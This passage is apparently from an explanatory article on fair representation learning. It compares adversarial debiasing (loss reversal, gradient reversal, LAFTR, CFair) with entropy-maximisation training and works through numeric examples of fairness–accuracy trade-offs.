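# Adversarial debiasing and entropy maximisation for fair feature learning: how they compare and when fairness costs accuracy

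## What makes learned features fair?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns records about people into features. These features should still help predict something useful, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, while revealing as little as possible about a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Adversarial debiasing and entropy maximisation are two ways of training a neural network to produce such features. Both use an adversary, a second network that predicts the attribute.

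A neural network usually makes a prediction in two stages, as *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes for deep models in general. An encoder turns the input X into a list of numbers Z, called the features or the representation. A classifier, often much smaller than the encoder, then turns Z into a prediction Ŷ of the target Y. For a loan application, X might hold income, occupation, postcode and credit history, while Z might be 64 numbers with no individual names. Training adjusts the encoder until Z holds whatever helps to predict Y. The prediction depends on X only through Z, so the classifier cannot use anything that Z leaves out. The sensitive attribute S is the label of the group a person belongs to.

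### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sensitive attribute S from the data before training is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because other inputs, known as proxies, usually encode S too.

A single feature can be a proxy for a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and points out that even one value in a column can be enough. In the Adult data, a set of US census records widely used in fairness research, the entry "Husband" in the relationship column identifies a man almost as well as the gender column would. An average measure such as correlation can miss such a proxy, since the column may reveal little about people with other values.

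Other proxies predict S well only in combination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of browsing history. A visit to pinterest.com had a small statistical association with being female, too weak to identify anyone, but a history contains hundreds of such visits. Suppose an input follows a bell curve in each of two equally sized groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess of S from that input is right 54% of the time. With 100 independent inputs of the same kind, it is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. Deleting the one or two most predictive columns therefore does little to hide S.

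In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this by training a classifier to predict S from all the other inputs and recording how well it separates the groups.

Images have no column for race or sex that could be deleted. *Reading Race* (2021) reported that standard deep networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even cropped and noisy ones, though clinical experts could not. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the features of five large pretrained models, none of which had been trained for that purpose. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups, with chance at 50%) ranged from 68% to 91% on one collection of scans and from 69% to 95% on another.

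### Two definitions of a fair prediction

Hiding S is a means to an end, and the end is usually a statement about predictions. The methods in this field mostly aim at one of two such statements. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. For two groups, A and B:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares only people who have the same true label:

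P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 1, the formula requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and when y = 0, it requires equal false-positive rates. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) measure the equalised odds gap by adding the differences between groups in these two rates.

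A perfect classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still violate demographic parity. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 150 of the 500 in group A (30%) and 50 of the 500 in group B (10%) have a positive label. These rates are close to those in the Adult data, where, by Ceccon and colleagues' count, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 a year. A classifier that gets every label right has a positive rate of 30% in group A and 10% in group B, so its demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, so its equalised odds gap is zero.

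For comparison, suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to exactly 100 people in each group and chooses them as well as it can. In group A, it selects 100 of the 150 people with positive labels and misses the other 50. In group B, only 50 people have positive labels, so it selects all of them and must add 50 people with negative labels.

| | Perfect classifier, group A | Perfect classifier, group B | Equal-rate classifier, group A | Equal-rate classifier, group B |
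|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| True-positive rate | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Errors | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The equal-rate classifier has no demographic parity gap, but its equalised odds gap is 44 points, 33 from the difference in true positive rates and 11 from the difference in false positive rates. It misclassifies 100 people. A theorem in Zhao and Gordon (2019), *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, implies that no classifier with demographic parity can make fewer errors on this population.

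Hardt and colleagues raise both of the objections to demographic parity that the table illustrates. Demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever the groups' rates of positive labels (their base rates) differ, and it permits careful selection in one group alongside careless selection in the other. These objections are serious, but they assume that Y is right. If Y records arrests and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, a classifier that reproduces Y perfectly also reproduces the patrol pattern, yet its equalised odds gap is zero. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point about any target that reflects existing injustice. There is some evidence that the problem is large in practice. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted training data in several ways, tested the resulting models on clean data, and found that biased labels combined with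 strong proxies did far more damage than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group. The choice between the definitions therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts the labels.

### What hiding S guarantees

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) moved the fairness requirement from the prediction to the features. Its method gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a small set of "prototypes", and its training objective had three terms. The first rewarded prototypes that described the original record well, the second rewarded accurate prediction of Y, and the third penalised any difference between the groups in how often their members were assigned to each prototype. The paper described encoding the data as well as possible and obscuring group membership as competing goals.

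The reason for working on the features is a short piece of algebra. Let h(z) be the probability that some classifier gives a positive prediction to a person whose features are z. The positive rate in group s is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = Σ_z h(z) · P(Z = z | S = s)

Suppose a classifier h uses only the learned features Z, and let S be the group a person belongs to. The rate of positive predictions in group s is P(h(Z) = 1 | S = s) = Σ_z P(h(z) = 1) P(Z = z | S = s) (with an integral in place of the sum if Z is continuous). If Z is independent of S, then P(Z = z | S = s) is the same for both groups, so the sum is too. This holds for any h, so every classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity, even one designed to discriminate.

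Real features are never exactly independent of S, so Madras and colleagues bound the demographic parity gap that the remaining dependence allows. The total variation distance between the groups is the largest difference in the rate at which they get a yes on any yes-or-no test on Z. No classifier on Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than this distance, because a classifier is a yes-or-no test. When the groups are of equal size, the distance also determines how accurately anyone can guess S from Z. For example, if the distance is 20 percentage points, the best guess is right 60% of the time.

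Equalised odds needs a different condition. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove that every classifier on Z satisfies equalised odds if Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with Y = 1, and also among people with Y = 0. The algebra above applies separately within each value of Y. Z may still differ between the groups overall, but only because their shares of positive labels differ. Zhao and colleagues also show that under this condition no classifier's demographic parity gap can exceed the difference in base rates, which is 20 points in the example.

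When the groups have different rates of positive labels, features can satisfy both kinds of independence only if they carry no information about Y. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have positive labels, and let p₁ and p₀ be the distributions of Z among people with positive and negative labels. If the features match within each value of Y, then group A's overall distribution is 0.3p₁ + 0.7p₀ and group B's is 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₀. These are equal only if p₁ = p₀, which means Z is independent of Y. Whoever trains the encoder therefore has to decide which definition to pursue.

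### Measuring what the features reveal

"Independent" is a yes-or-no matter, and training needs a quantity that can go up or down by degrees. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of S is the average uncertainty about a person's group before one knows anything else about that person:

H(S) = −Σ_s P(S = s) · log₂ P(S = s)

H(S) is measured in bits. For two equally large groups it is exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For unequal groups it is lower, because guessing the larger group is right more than half the time. In the Adult data, where 68% of the people are men, it is about 0.90 bits.

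The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains once one has seen the features. To calculate it, take the entropy of S among people who share a value of Z, then average over the values, weighting each by how common it is. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

It counts how many bits Z reveals about S. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

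The running example gives a small calculation. Suppose that the encoder is ideal for the task and produces a single feature equal to the true label, Z = Y. Of the 200 people with Z = 1, 150 belong to group A, which is 75%, and the entropy of a 75/25 split is 0.81 bits. Of the 800 people with Z = 0, 350 belong to group A, which is about 44%, and the entropy of that split is 0.99 bits. The weighted average is

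H(S|Z) = 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95 bits

and so I(S;Z) ≈ 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 bits. That looks negligible. It is nevertheless the mutual information that goes with the perfect classifier's 20-point parity gap, and with a 60% chance of guessing a person's group correctly. Small values of I(S;Z) deserve some suspicion for this reason.

H(S) depends only on the make-up of the population, so the encoder can hide S only by raising H(S|Z) until it reaches H(S). For equalised odds, the same comparison applies within each value of Y, so the goal is H(S|Z,Y) = H(S|Y). The feature Z = Y meets this goal but fails the unconditional one. In a real network, Z has many dimensions and nobody can calculate H(S|Z) directly, so both training methods estimate it from an adversary's predictions.

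### Features that other people reuse

There are simpler ways to get a single fair classifier, such as adjusting its decisions after training. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argue that the one advantage unique to fair features is a division of labour. A trusted party with access to S trains the encoder and shares only Z, and a company that never sees S builds whatever models it likes from Z. Zemel and colleagues (2013) described this arrangement with an "impartial party" and a "vendor". Madras and colleagues distinguish an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, from an adversarial one, who tries to discriminate. If Z is independent of S, the fairness guarantee holds for both kinds of vendor.

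Zemel and colleagues trained features on the Adult data to predict income while hiding gender, then reused them to predict age. Compared with a model trained on the raw inputs, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the demographic parity gap fell by more than 97%. However, they used only one simple linear predictor to check that the features hid gender. Chouldechova and Roth warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that a user with a more powerful model might recover what the original adversary had missed. In 2024, Cerrato and colleagues ran an automated search for such models and found serious failures in several methods of this kind.

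The guarantee has other limits, even for a perfect encoder. It covers only models that use Z alone, so it no longer holds if a vendor adds a postcode column back in. For equalised odds, it also covers only one target. Features that match across groups within each value of income might not match within each value of another label that a vendor chooses to predict. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that nobody can guarantee the fairness of features without access to the data distribution on which people will use them. For example, an encoder that hides S perfectly among this year's loan applicants may leak it among next year's.

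## How does training against an adversary work?

Adversarial training uses the adversary's running estimate of H(S|Z) as a training signal for the encoder. As the adversary gets better at predicting S, the encoder changes to make its predictions worse. A classifier trained on the same features keeps them useful for predicting Y.

### One training step

Each training record contains the inputs X, the target Y and the group S. Training processes the records in small batches, often of 64 or fewer. For each batch, the encoder turns every input x into features z. The classifier turns z into a probability for each value of Y, and the adversary turns the same z into a probability for each group, written q(s|z).

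Each of these two networks then gets a loss, usually the cross-entropy. This is the average, over the batch, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. In bits, the adversary's loss for one person is 0.15 if it gave 90% to that person's true group, 1 if it gave 50%, and 3.3 if it gave 10%. Let L_Y be the classifier's loss and L_S the adversary's.

Finally, the weights change. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. The classifier's weights take a step that lowers L_Y, and the adversary's weights take a step that lowers L_S. The encoder's weights take a step that lowers L_Y − λL_S, which means helping the classifier and hurting the adversary at once. In one formula, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the dominant approach to learning fair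 features, training looks for

min (encoder, classifier) max (adversary) L_Y − λ · L_S

L_S enters the expression with a minus sign, so the adversary maximises the expression by lowering L_S. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that without the L_Y term there is a trivial solution in which the encoder gives everyone the same features.

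### Alternating updates and gradient reversal

Ideally, the adversary would train to its optimum before every change to the encoder. That is far too slow, so in practice the two take turns:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of records (x, y, s)

    # adversary's turn: encoder and classifier stay fixed
    z = encoder(x)
    L_S = cross_entropy(adversary(z), s)
    change the adversary's weights to lower L_S

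    # encoder's turn: adversary stays fixed
    z = encoder(x)
    L_Y = cross_entropy(classifier(z), y)
    L_S = cross_entropy(adversary(z), s)
    change the encoder's and classifier's weights
        to lower L_Y - λ * L_S
```

Edwards and Storkey use a fresh batch for each turn. The update lines in their published pseudocode swap the two sets of weights, so a correct reimplementation follows their formula instead. They call the procedure a heuristic. The solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of the alternating updates, but they do not guarantee that training will reach it.

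The alternative came from domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one kind of data and using it on another. There the "group" is the source of an image, and the features should not reveal it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass the layer copies its input. On the backward pass, when the gradients travel from the losses back towards the input, it multiplies them by −λ:

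```
reverse(z):
    forward pass:  return z unchanged
    backward pass: multiply the gradient by -λ

repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of records (x, y, s)
    z = encoder(x)
    loss = cross_entropy(classifier(z), y)
         + cross_entropy(adversary(reverse(z)), s)
    run one backward pass and change all weights to lower the loss
```

The adversary's weights lie above the gradient reversal layer, so they get the ordinary gradient and the adversary improves, while the encoder's weights lie below it and get the gradient with its sign flipped. No real function returns its input unchanged and also has a negative derivative, but standard software only needs a rule for the forward pass and another for the backward pass.

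The same value of λ can have different effects in different versions of the method. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ multiplies the adversary's loss instead. The encoder's update is the same, but λ also scales the adversary's own updates, so with plain gradient descent a small λ makes the adversary learn slowly.

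*One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019) uses reversal to adapt an existing classifier. It adds one layer near the top of the network to produce the fair features, and a second output to predict S. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) compared alternation with reversal in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* and chose reversal. They say alternation gives more control over the balance between encoder and adversary, while reversal keeps the two in step and is easier to optimise.

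### The best possible adversary

Suppose the encoder stays fixed and the adversary trains for as long as it likes. Among the people who share some features z, let p(s|z) be the true share of group s. The adversary's average loss on these people is

−Σ_s p(s|z) · log₂ q(s|z) = −Σ_s p(s|z) · log₂ p(s|z) + Σ_s p(s|z) · log₂ [p(s|z) / q(s|z)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true shares, which the adversary cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. It is never negative: because the logarithm is a concave function, Σ p · log₂(q/p) is at most log₂ Σ p · (q/p) = log₂ Σ q, which is at most log₂ 1 = 0. It is zero only if q(s|z) = p(s|z) for every group. The adversary's best response is therefore to output the true shares. Averaging over all z gives

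L_S = H(S|Z) + the average divergence between p(s|z) and q(s|z)

and the smallest possible L_S is H(S|Z). Xie and colleagues prove the same result and apply it to the classifier too, whose smallest possible loss is H(Y|Z). With both networks at their best, the encoder's problem becomes

min (encoder) H(Y|Z) − λ · H(S|Z)

The second term therefore pushes the mutual information I(S;Z) down.

The invented population of 1,000 people, in which 30% of group A and 10% of group B have positive labels, illustrates the effect of λ. Three possible encoders each produce a single feature: the true label, the prediction of the equal-rate classifier (which picks 100 people from each group), or the same value for everyone. The best encoder is the one with the lowest objective.

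| Feature Z | H(Y\|Z) | H(S\|Z) | Objective at λ = 1 | Objective at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 0.953 | −0.95 | −19.06 |
| Equal-rate prediction | 0.432 | 1 | −0.57 | −19.57 |
| Same value for everyone | 0.722 | 1 | −0.28 | −19.28 |

At λ = 1, predicting the true label scores better on the objective than the equal-rate prediction, even though the true label has a 20-point demographic parity gap. The equal-rate prediction scores better only when λ exceeds about 9, because a 20-point gap amounts to just 0.05 bits of information about S, while removing it loses 0.43 bits about Y. A sensible λ therefore depends on the data and can be well above 1. Edwards and Storkey drew the adversary's weight at random between 0 and 50 and the classifier's between 0 and 10. On the Adult data, the demographic parity gap fell roughly linearly as the adversary's share of the two weights rose,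 until further increases had little effect.

If S and Y are independent, removing S need not make Y harder to predict. Xie and colleagues give the example of recognising a face under different lighting, where discarding the lighting does not hurt accuracy and may improve it. The ideal encoder is then the same for every λ. They contrast this with fairness problems, where gender or age often helps to predict Y and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

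All of this assumes an optimal adversary. A real one leaves some divergence in L_S, and the encoder can raise L_S by increasing that divergence without hiding anything. An adversary that has fallen behind the encoder can therefore have a high loss while H(S|Z) has hardly moved. (The entropy objective replaces only the λL_S term in the encoder's update; the adversary trains in the same way.)

### A bound on discrimination

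Edwards and Storkey's model, called ALFR (adversarial learned fair representations), adds a decoder, a network that reconstructs X from Z. Its objective is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the classifier's loss and the negative of the adversary's loss. The decoder is meant to keep the features reusable. Training an encoder only to predict income gives it no incentive to keep other information about a person, so the features would be of little use to a vendor who wants to predict something else. Madras and colleagues, who built on the design in 2018, found that without reconstruction the adversary removed any information not needed to predict the original label. For features meant for reuse, they got better results by dropping the classifier and keeping only the decoder and the adversary.

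ALFR also comes with a bound on the demographic parity gap, a narrower relative of the total variation bound. It considers only some family of yes-or-no tests on Z, such as all the tests that a network of a certain size can compute. If d is the largest difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" on any test in the family, no classifier in the family can have a gap above d. (Edwards and Storkey state the result with the H-divergence, which is 2d.)

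The guarantee covers only classifiers in the family. Suppose Z is a single number that is always 0 in group B and is either −1 or 1, with equal chances, in group A. Testing whether Z exceeds some threshold produces a gap of at most 50 points, while testing whether Z differs from 0 produces a gap of 100. An adversary restricted to thresholds would therefore miss at least half the gap that a more flexible vendor could produce with these features.

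### When one group is much larger

The bound concerns the largest gap between the groups, whereas the adversary in ALFR minimises cross-entropy. Madras and colleagues show that the two can come apart when one group is much larger than the other. In their example, 95% of people are in group 0 and 5% in group 1, and Z is a single bit:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

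The best cross-entropy adversary outputs the true share of group 1 at each value of Z, which is 3% when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so its best guess is always group 0, and as a yes-or-no test it finds no gap. Yet Z = 1 for 40% of group 1 and only 3% of group 0, so a classifier that accepts people with Z = 1 has a 37-point gap in acceptance rates.

The example slightly overstates the problem. During training the encoder responds to the adversary's probabilities, not its final guess, and those probabilities are 3% for some people and 40% for others. The signal is still weak, because cross-entropy is an average over people and only one person in twenty here belongs to the smaller group. I(S;Z) is about 0.05 bits, the same as for the 20-point gap in the population with equal groups. If each group counted equally, it would be about 0.17 bits.

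LAFTR (learned adversarially fair and transferable representations), the method of Madras and colleagues, does count each group equally. Its adversary outputs a number h(z) between 0 and 1 and maximises

1 − (average of |h(z) − s| in group 0) − (average of |h(z) − s| in group 1)

This is the group-normalised L1 (absolute difference) loss with its sign changed. If h answers only 0 or 1, it equals P(h = 1 | S = 1) − P(h = 1 | S = 0), the gap between the groups in how often h answers 1. On the example above, the best adversary scores 0.37. In general, the best adversary answers 1 wherever z is more common in group 1 than in group 0, and its score is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of z. The encoder then minimises this distance, which limits every classifier's demographic parity gap and doesn't depend on the group sizes.

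The practical advantage of the L1 loss is less certain. Madras and colleagues admit that it can be hard to optimise with gradients, and its improvement over cross-entropy on the Adult data was uneven. A year later, Zhao and colleagues compared LAFTR with a version of their method that used cross-entropy, weighted to balance the groups. Their version reduced the equalised odds gap on Adult further, but it had two adversaries and LAFTR had one, so the comparison does not establish which loss is better. The safer conclusion seems to be that balancing the groups helps, since both methods do it.

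### An adversary on the output

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives the adversary only the model's output Ŷ, as a probability rather than a final yes or no. The best-response argument still holds with Ŷ in place of Z. If the best possible adversary cannot get its loss below H(S), then Ŷ is independent of S and the model satisfies demographic parity.

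Their other change concerns the model's update. Let g be the gradient of L_Y and h the gradient of L_S, both with respect to the model's weights. The minimax formula tells the model to step against g − λh. If g and h point in similar directions, lowering L_Y also lowers L_S, and for a small λ the step as a whole can help the adversary. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the projection of g onto h, which is the part of g that lies along h:

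g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] · h − λh

The remaining part of g is at right angles to h, so to a first approximation it doesn't change the adversary's loss, L_S. Only the last term changes L_S, and it always increases it.

Suppose a model has two weights. Raising the first by a small unit raises L_Y by 3 and L_S by 1, while raising the second by the same amount raises L_Y by 4 and leaves L_S unchanged, so g = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0). With λ = 1 and no projection, the weights move by (−2, −4). This lowers L_Y by 22 but also lowers L_S by 2, helping the adversary. With the projection, the weights move by (1, −4), which lowers L_Y by only 13 but raises L_S by 1.

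The formula removes g's component along h, whether it points with h or against it. If g were (−3, 4), raising the first weight would both lower L_Y and raise L_S. The plain step would lower L_Y by 28 and raise L_S by 4, while the projected step would do worse on both counts, lowering L_Y by 19 and raising L_S by 1. The projection protects against steps that help the adversary, but it also weakens some steps that would have hurt it. It also needs g and h separately, which a single backward pass with gradient reversal does not provide.

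Madras and colleagues argue against giving the adversary only the classifier's output, Ŷ. However good such an adversary is, it can measure only that one classifier's gap. Training against it amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty, and another classifier built on the same features may still discriminate. An adversary on the features, Z, covers every classifier built on them. In the paper's tests on health insurance records, features trained against an output adversary were no fairer on new tasks than features trained with a simple fairness penalty. The objection matters much less for a company that will only ever use the one model, and the adversary can then be very small.

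### Giving the adversary the true label

Giving the adversary Y as well as Z changes the goal from demographic parity to equalised odds. The adversary's best response is then p(s|z,y), and its smallest loss is H(S|Z,Y). The encoder raises that loss towards its maximum, H(S|Y), and reaches it only when Z is independent of S among people with the same Y, which is the condition for equalised odds.

In the population of 1,000, an adversary that is given Y reaches 0.95 bits from the label alone. The feature Z = Y gives the adversary no further information, so the encoder can keep it without penalty.

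Zhang and colleagues used this version on the Adult data in 2018, with a logistic regression as the model, to predict who earns more than $50,000. Error rates on the test set were:

| | Women, ordinary training | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary training | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners classed as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners classed as low | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

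The equalised odds gap, which adds the differences between men and women in false positive and false negative rates, fell from about 15 points to under 2, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Most of the narrowing came from new mistakes, as the model missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly classed 193 more low-earning women as high earners. The rate at which it missed high-earning women barely changed. At first the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, and Zhang and colleagues fixed this by raising λ during training. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found the Adult data unsuitable for benchmarking methods of this kind.

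Feeding Y to a single adversary is the simplest option. LAFTR does this and also averages its loss separately over the four combinations of group and label, so that the adversary's best score bounds the equalised odds gap. CFair, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains two adversaries, one on the people with Y = 0 and one on those with Y = 1:

min (encoder, classifier) max (adversaries) BER_Y − λ · (BER_S among Y = 0 + BER_S among Y = 1)

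BER is the balanced error rate, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so each class counts equally, however rare it is. Error rates have no useful gradient, so CFair uses cross-entropy instead, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency.

CFair also uses the balanced error for the target, because equalised odds alone does not make a model equally accurate for both groups. When equalised odds holds exactly, the difference between the groups' overall error rates is

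(difference in base rates) × |false-positive rate − false-negative rate|

If groups A and B have base rates of 30% and 10%, and both have a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, the classifier's error is 16% in group A and 12% in group B. Making the false-positive and false-negative rates equal to each other removes this difference. On Adult, the other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested left a difference in error of around 12 points, while CFair at its highest λ brought it almost to zero. CFair lost accuracy on Adult because the balanced error gives high earners, who are only a quarter of the people in the dataset, as much total weight as everyone else. On COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with nearly balanced labels, CFair lost the least accuracy of the methods compared.

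Adel and colleagues aim for equal error rates in a different way. They multiply the adversary's loss on each person by the probability that the classifier gets that person wrong, so the adversary learns to predict S mainly for misclassified people.

An example from image recognition gives a further reason to condition on the label. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) considers a collection of cat and dog photographs in which most of the dogs happen to have dark fur, although fur colour is unrelated to the label in the real world. Even a perfect classifier's output depends on fur colour in this collection, because there are more dark dogs than dark cats. Among the dogs alone, the output does not depend on fur colour. The paper proves that when all the relationships are linear, the optimal classifier satisfies independence given the label but not plain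 independence, so a loss that enforces plain independence pushes the model away from the optimal classifier.

Reimers and colleagues say that the proof does not apply to most fairness problems. They give the example of a system that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy. Sex affects absence in real life as well as in the training data, so the assumption behind the proof fails. They also found that small samples reduce the accuracy of dependence estimates more when those estimates are conditioned on the label. This is a problem in training because each batch is a small sample.

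### What the method needs

Every version needs S for the training records. CFair's encoder takes only X, so a company can use the finished model without knowing anyone's group, which is an advantage over methods that adjust decisions group by group. The encoders of Xie and colleagues and of LAFTR also take S as an input, so they need it for every new person.

Including S as an input can help a model reach demographic parity while still using other features, even though the method aims to hide S. Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial example whose inputs are the group r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that is on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression scored people by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, while the model trained for demographic parity used 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u, since u − r has the same distribution in both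 groups. Without r, a logistic regression could reach demographic parity only by ignoring u.

Two widely used open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, implement the method in Zhang and colleagues' form, with the adversary on the output. Fairlearn's user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, covers classification and regression, with a choice of demographic parity or equalised odds. The user supplies the two networks. By default, Fairlearn enforces demographic parity, sets λ (which it calls alpha) to 1 and trains for one pass through the data. These settings are at best a starting point, since Zhang and colleagues had to raise λ during training. Defrance and colleagues record that version 0.6.1 of AI Fairness 360 allows only a network with one hidden layer and enforces only demographic parity.

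They also checked the documentation of both toolkits and found that a reader needs advanced knowledge of the field to work out what fairness guarantee the method gives. The theory guarantees fairness only when the adversary is the best possible and its loss has reached its maximum, H(S) or H(S|Y), and no toolkit can ensure both conditions for a user's own networks.

The choice of goal affects which fairness measures improve. In a worked example from Orange Data Mining, a visual data analysis program, adversarial debiasing cut the demographic parity gap between men and women from 17.8 points to 0.8. The measures based on true-positive and false-positive rates got worse, as one might expect when the adversary is not given Y.

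## What changes when the encoder maximises entropy instead?

Under loss reversal, the encoder raises the same number that the adversary lowers: L_S, the adversary's loss on people's true groups. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, gave the encoder a different number to work on. The adversary trains as before, but the encoder now makes the adversary's prediction as uniform as possible, with equal probabilities for all groups. The two sides have separate objectives:

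adversary: min L_S

encoder and classifier: min L_Y + λ · KL(q ‖ U)

Here q is the adversary's predicted distribution over the groups for one person, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of m groups a probability of 1/m. The divergence, averaged over people, is an entropy in disguise:

KL(q ‖ U) = Σ_s q(s|z) · ln [q(s|z) / (1/m)] = ln m − H(q)

Since ln m is constant, lowering the divergence means raising H(q), the entropy of the prediction. This section uses natural logarithms, as deep learning software does, so entropies are in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). With two groups, H(q) is 0.693 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.325 for 90/10 and 0 for 100/0.

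Roy and Boddeti call training with the entropy objective a non-zero-sum game. Loss reversal is zero-sum, because any rise in L_S helps the encoder and hurts the adversary by the same amount. With the entropy objective, both can gain at once. For example, if the adversary's probability for a person's true group goes from 2% to 30%, its loss falls and the entropy of its prediction rises.

In code, only the encoder's turn changes:

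```
    # encoder's turn: adversary stays fixed
    z = encoder(x)
    q = adversary(z)
    L_Y = cross_entropy(classifier(z), y)
    H = batch average of -sum(q * log(q))
    change the encoder's and classifier's weights
        to lower L_Y - λ * H
```

A gradient reversal layer cannot produce this update by itself, because the encoder and the adversary need the gradients of two different losses, and the layer only flips the sign of one gradient.

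### The uniform confusion loss

The encoder objective has a close relative in domain adaptation. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, wanted an image classifier trained on one collection of photographs, such as an online shop's product pictures, to work on another, such as webcam shots. They trained a domain classifier to predict the collection from the features, and trained the encoder to lower what they called the domain confusion loss:

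L_conf = −Σ_s (1/m) · ln q(s|z)

L_conf is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the prediction q, and it equals KL(U ‖ q) + ln m. The entropy objective reverses the two distributions and uses KL(q ‖ U). Both are lowest when q is uniform. But when the adversary is so confident that its probability for one group approaches zero, L_conf grows without limit, while KL(q ‖ U) never exceeds ln m.

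Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used the confusion loss from domain adaptation to reduce bias in face recognition. Their networks predicted one of four attributes (age, gender, ancestral origin or pose) from features that should not reveal the other three. Each hidden attribute had its own adversary, and before each encoder update they trained every adversary until its loss stopped falling. They preferred the confusion loss to gradient reversal because reversal penalises the adversary's correct guesses, while a uniform target leads to an adversary that is equally uninformative about every group.

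Roy and Boddeti's 2019 change was fairly small. They swapped the two arguments of the divergence, and added a theoretical analysis and a direct comparison with loss reversal.

### Records without a group label

L_S is −ln q at a person's true group, so updating the encoder by loss reversal requires that person's group label. The entropy H(q) sums over all groups, so it can be computed from the adversary's output alone, as can L_conf.

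Roy and Boddeti mention two uses for this. The encoder can still learn from records that lack S, and it can be trained without being shown anyone's group, which may be desirable for privacy. The adversary still needs S for some records, though, and the encoder learns about the groups through the adversary's gradients, so the privacy benefit seems modest.

Labels are often missing. Alvi and colleagues had age and gender labels for photographs of actors, ancestral origin labels for 14,000 images they had collected themselves, and pose labels for a third set. They computed each confusion loss on the collection with the relevant labels, which is also possible with loss reversal. A label-free term such as entropy could also be computed on the other collections. But an adversary trained on one collection may predict badly on another, and then its entropy there is little evidence of what the features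 reveal.

### Does loss reversal overlook an uneven prediction?

Roy and Boddeti's main argument against loss reversal is an example with three groups. If a person belongs to group 1, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) both give the adversary a log-likelihood of ln 0.33. Loss reversal therefore scores them alike, although the uneven prediction is more informative.

This is right for one person, but the loss is an average over many. Suppose the adversary is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true shares. Then of all the people who get the uneven prediction, 33% belong to group 1, 17% to group 2 and 50% to group 3. Their average log-likelihood is

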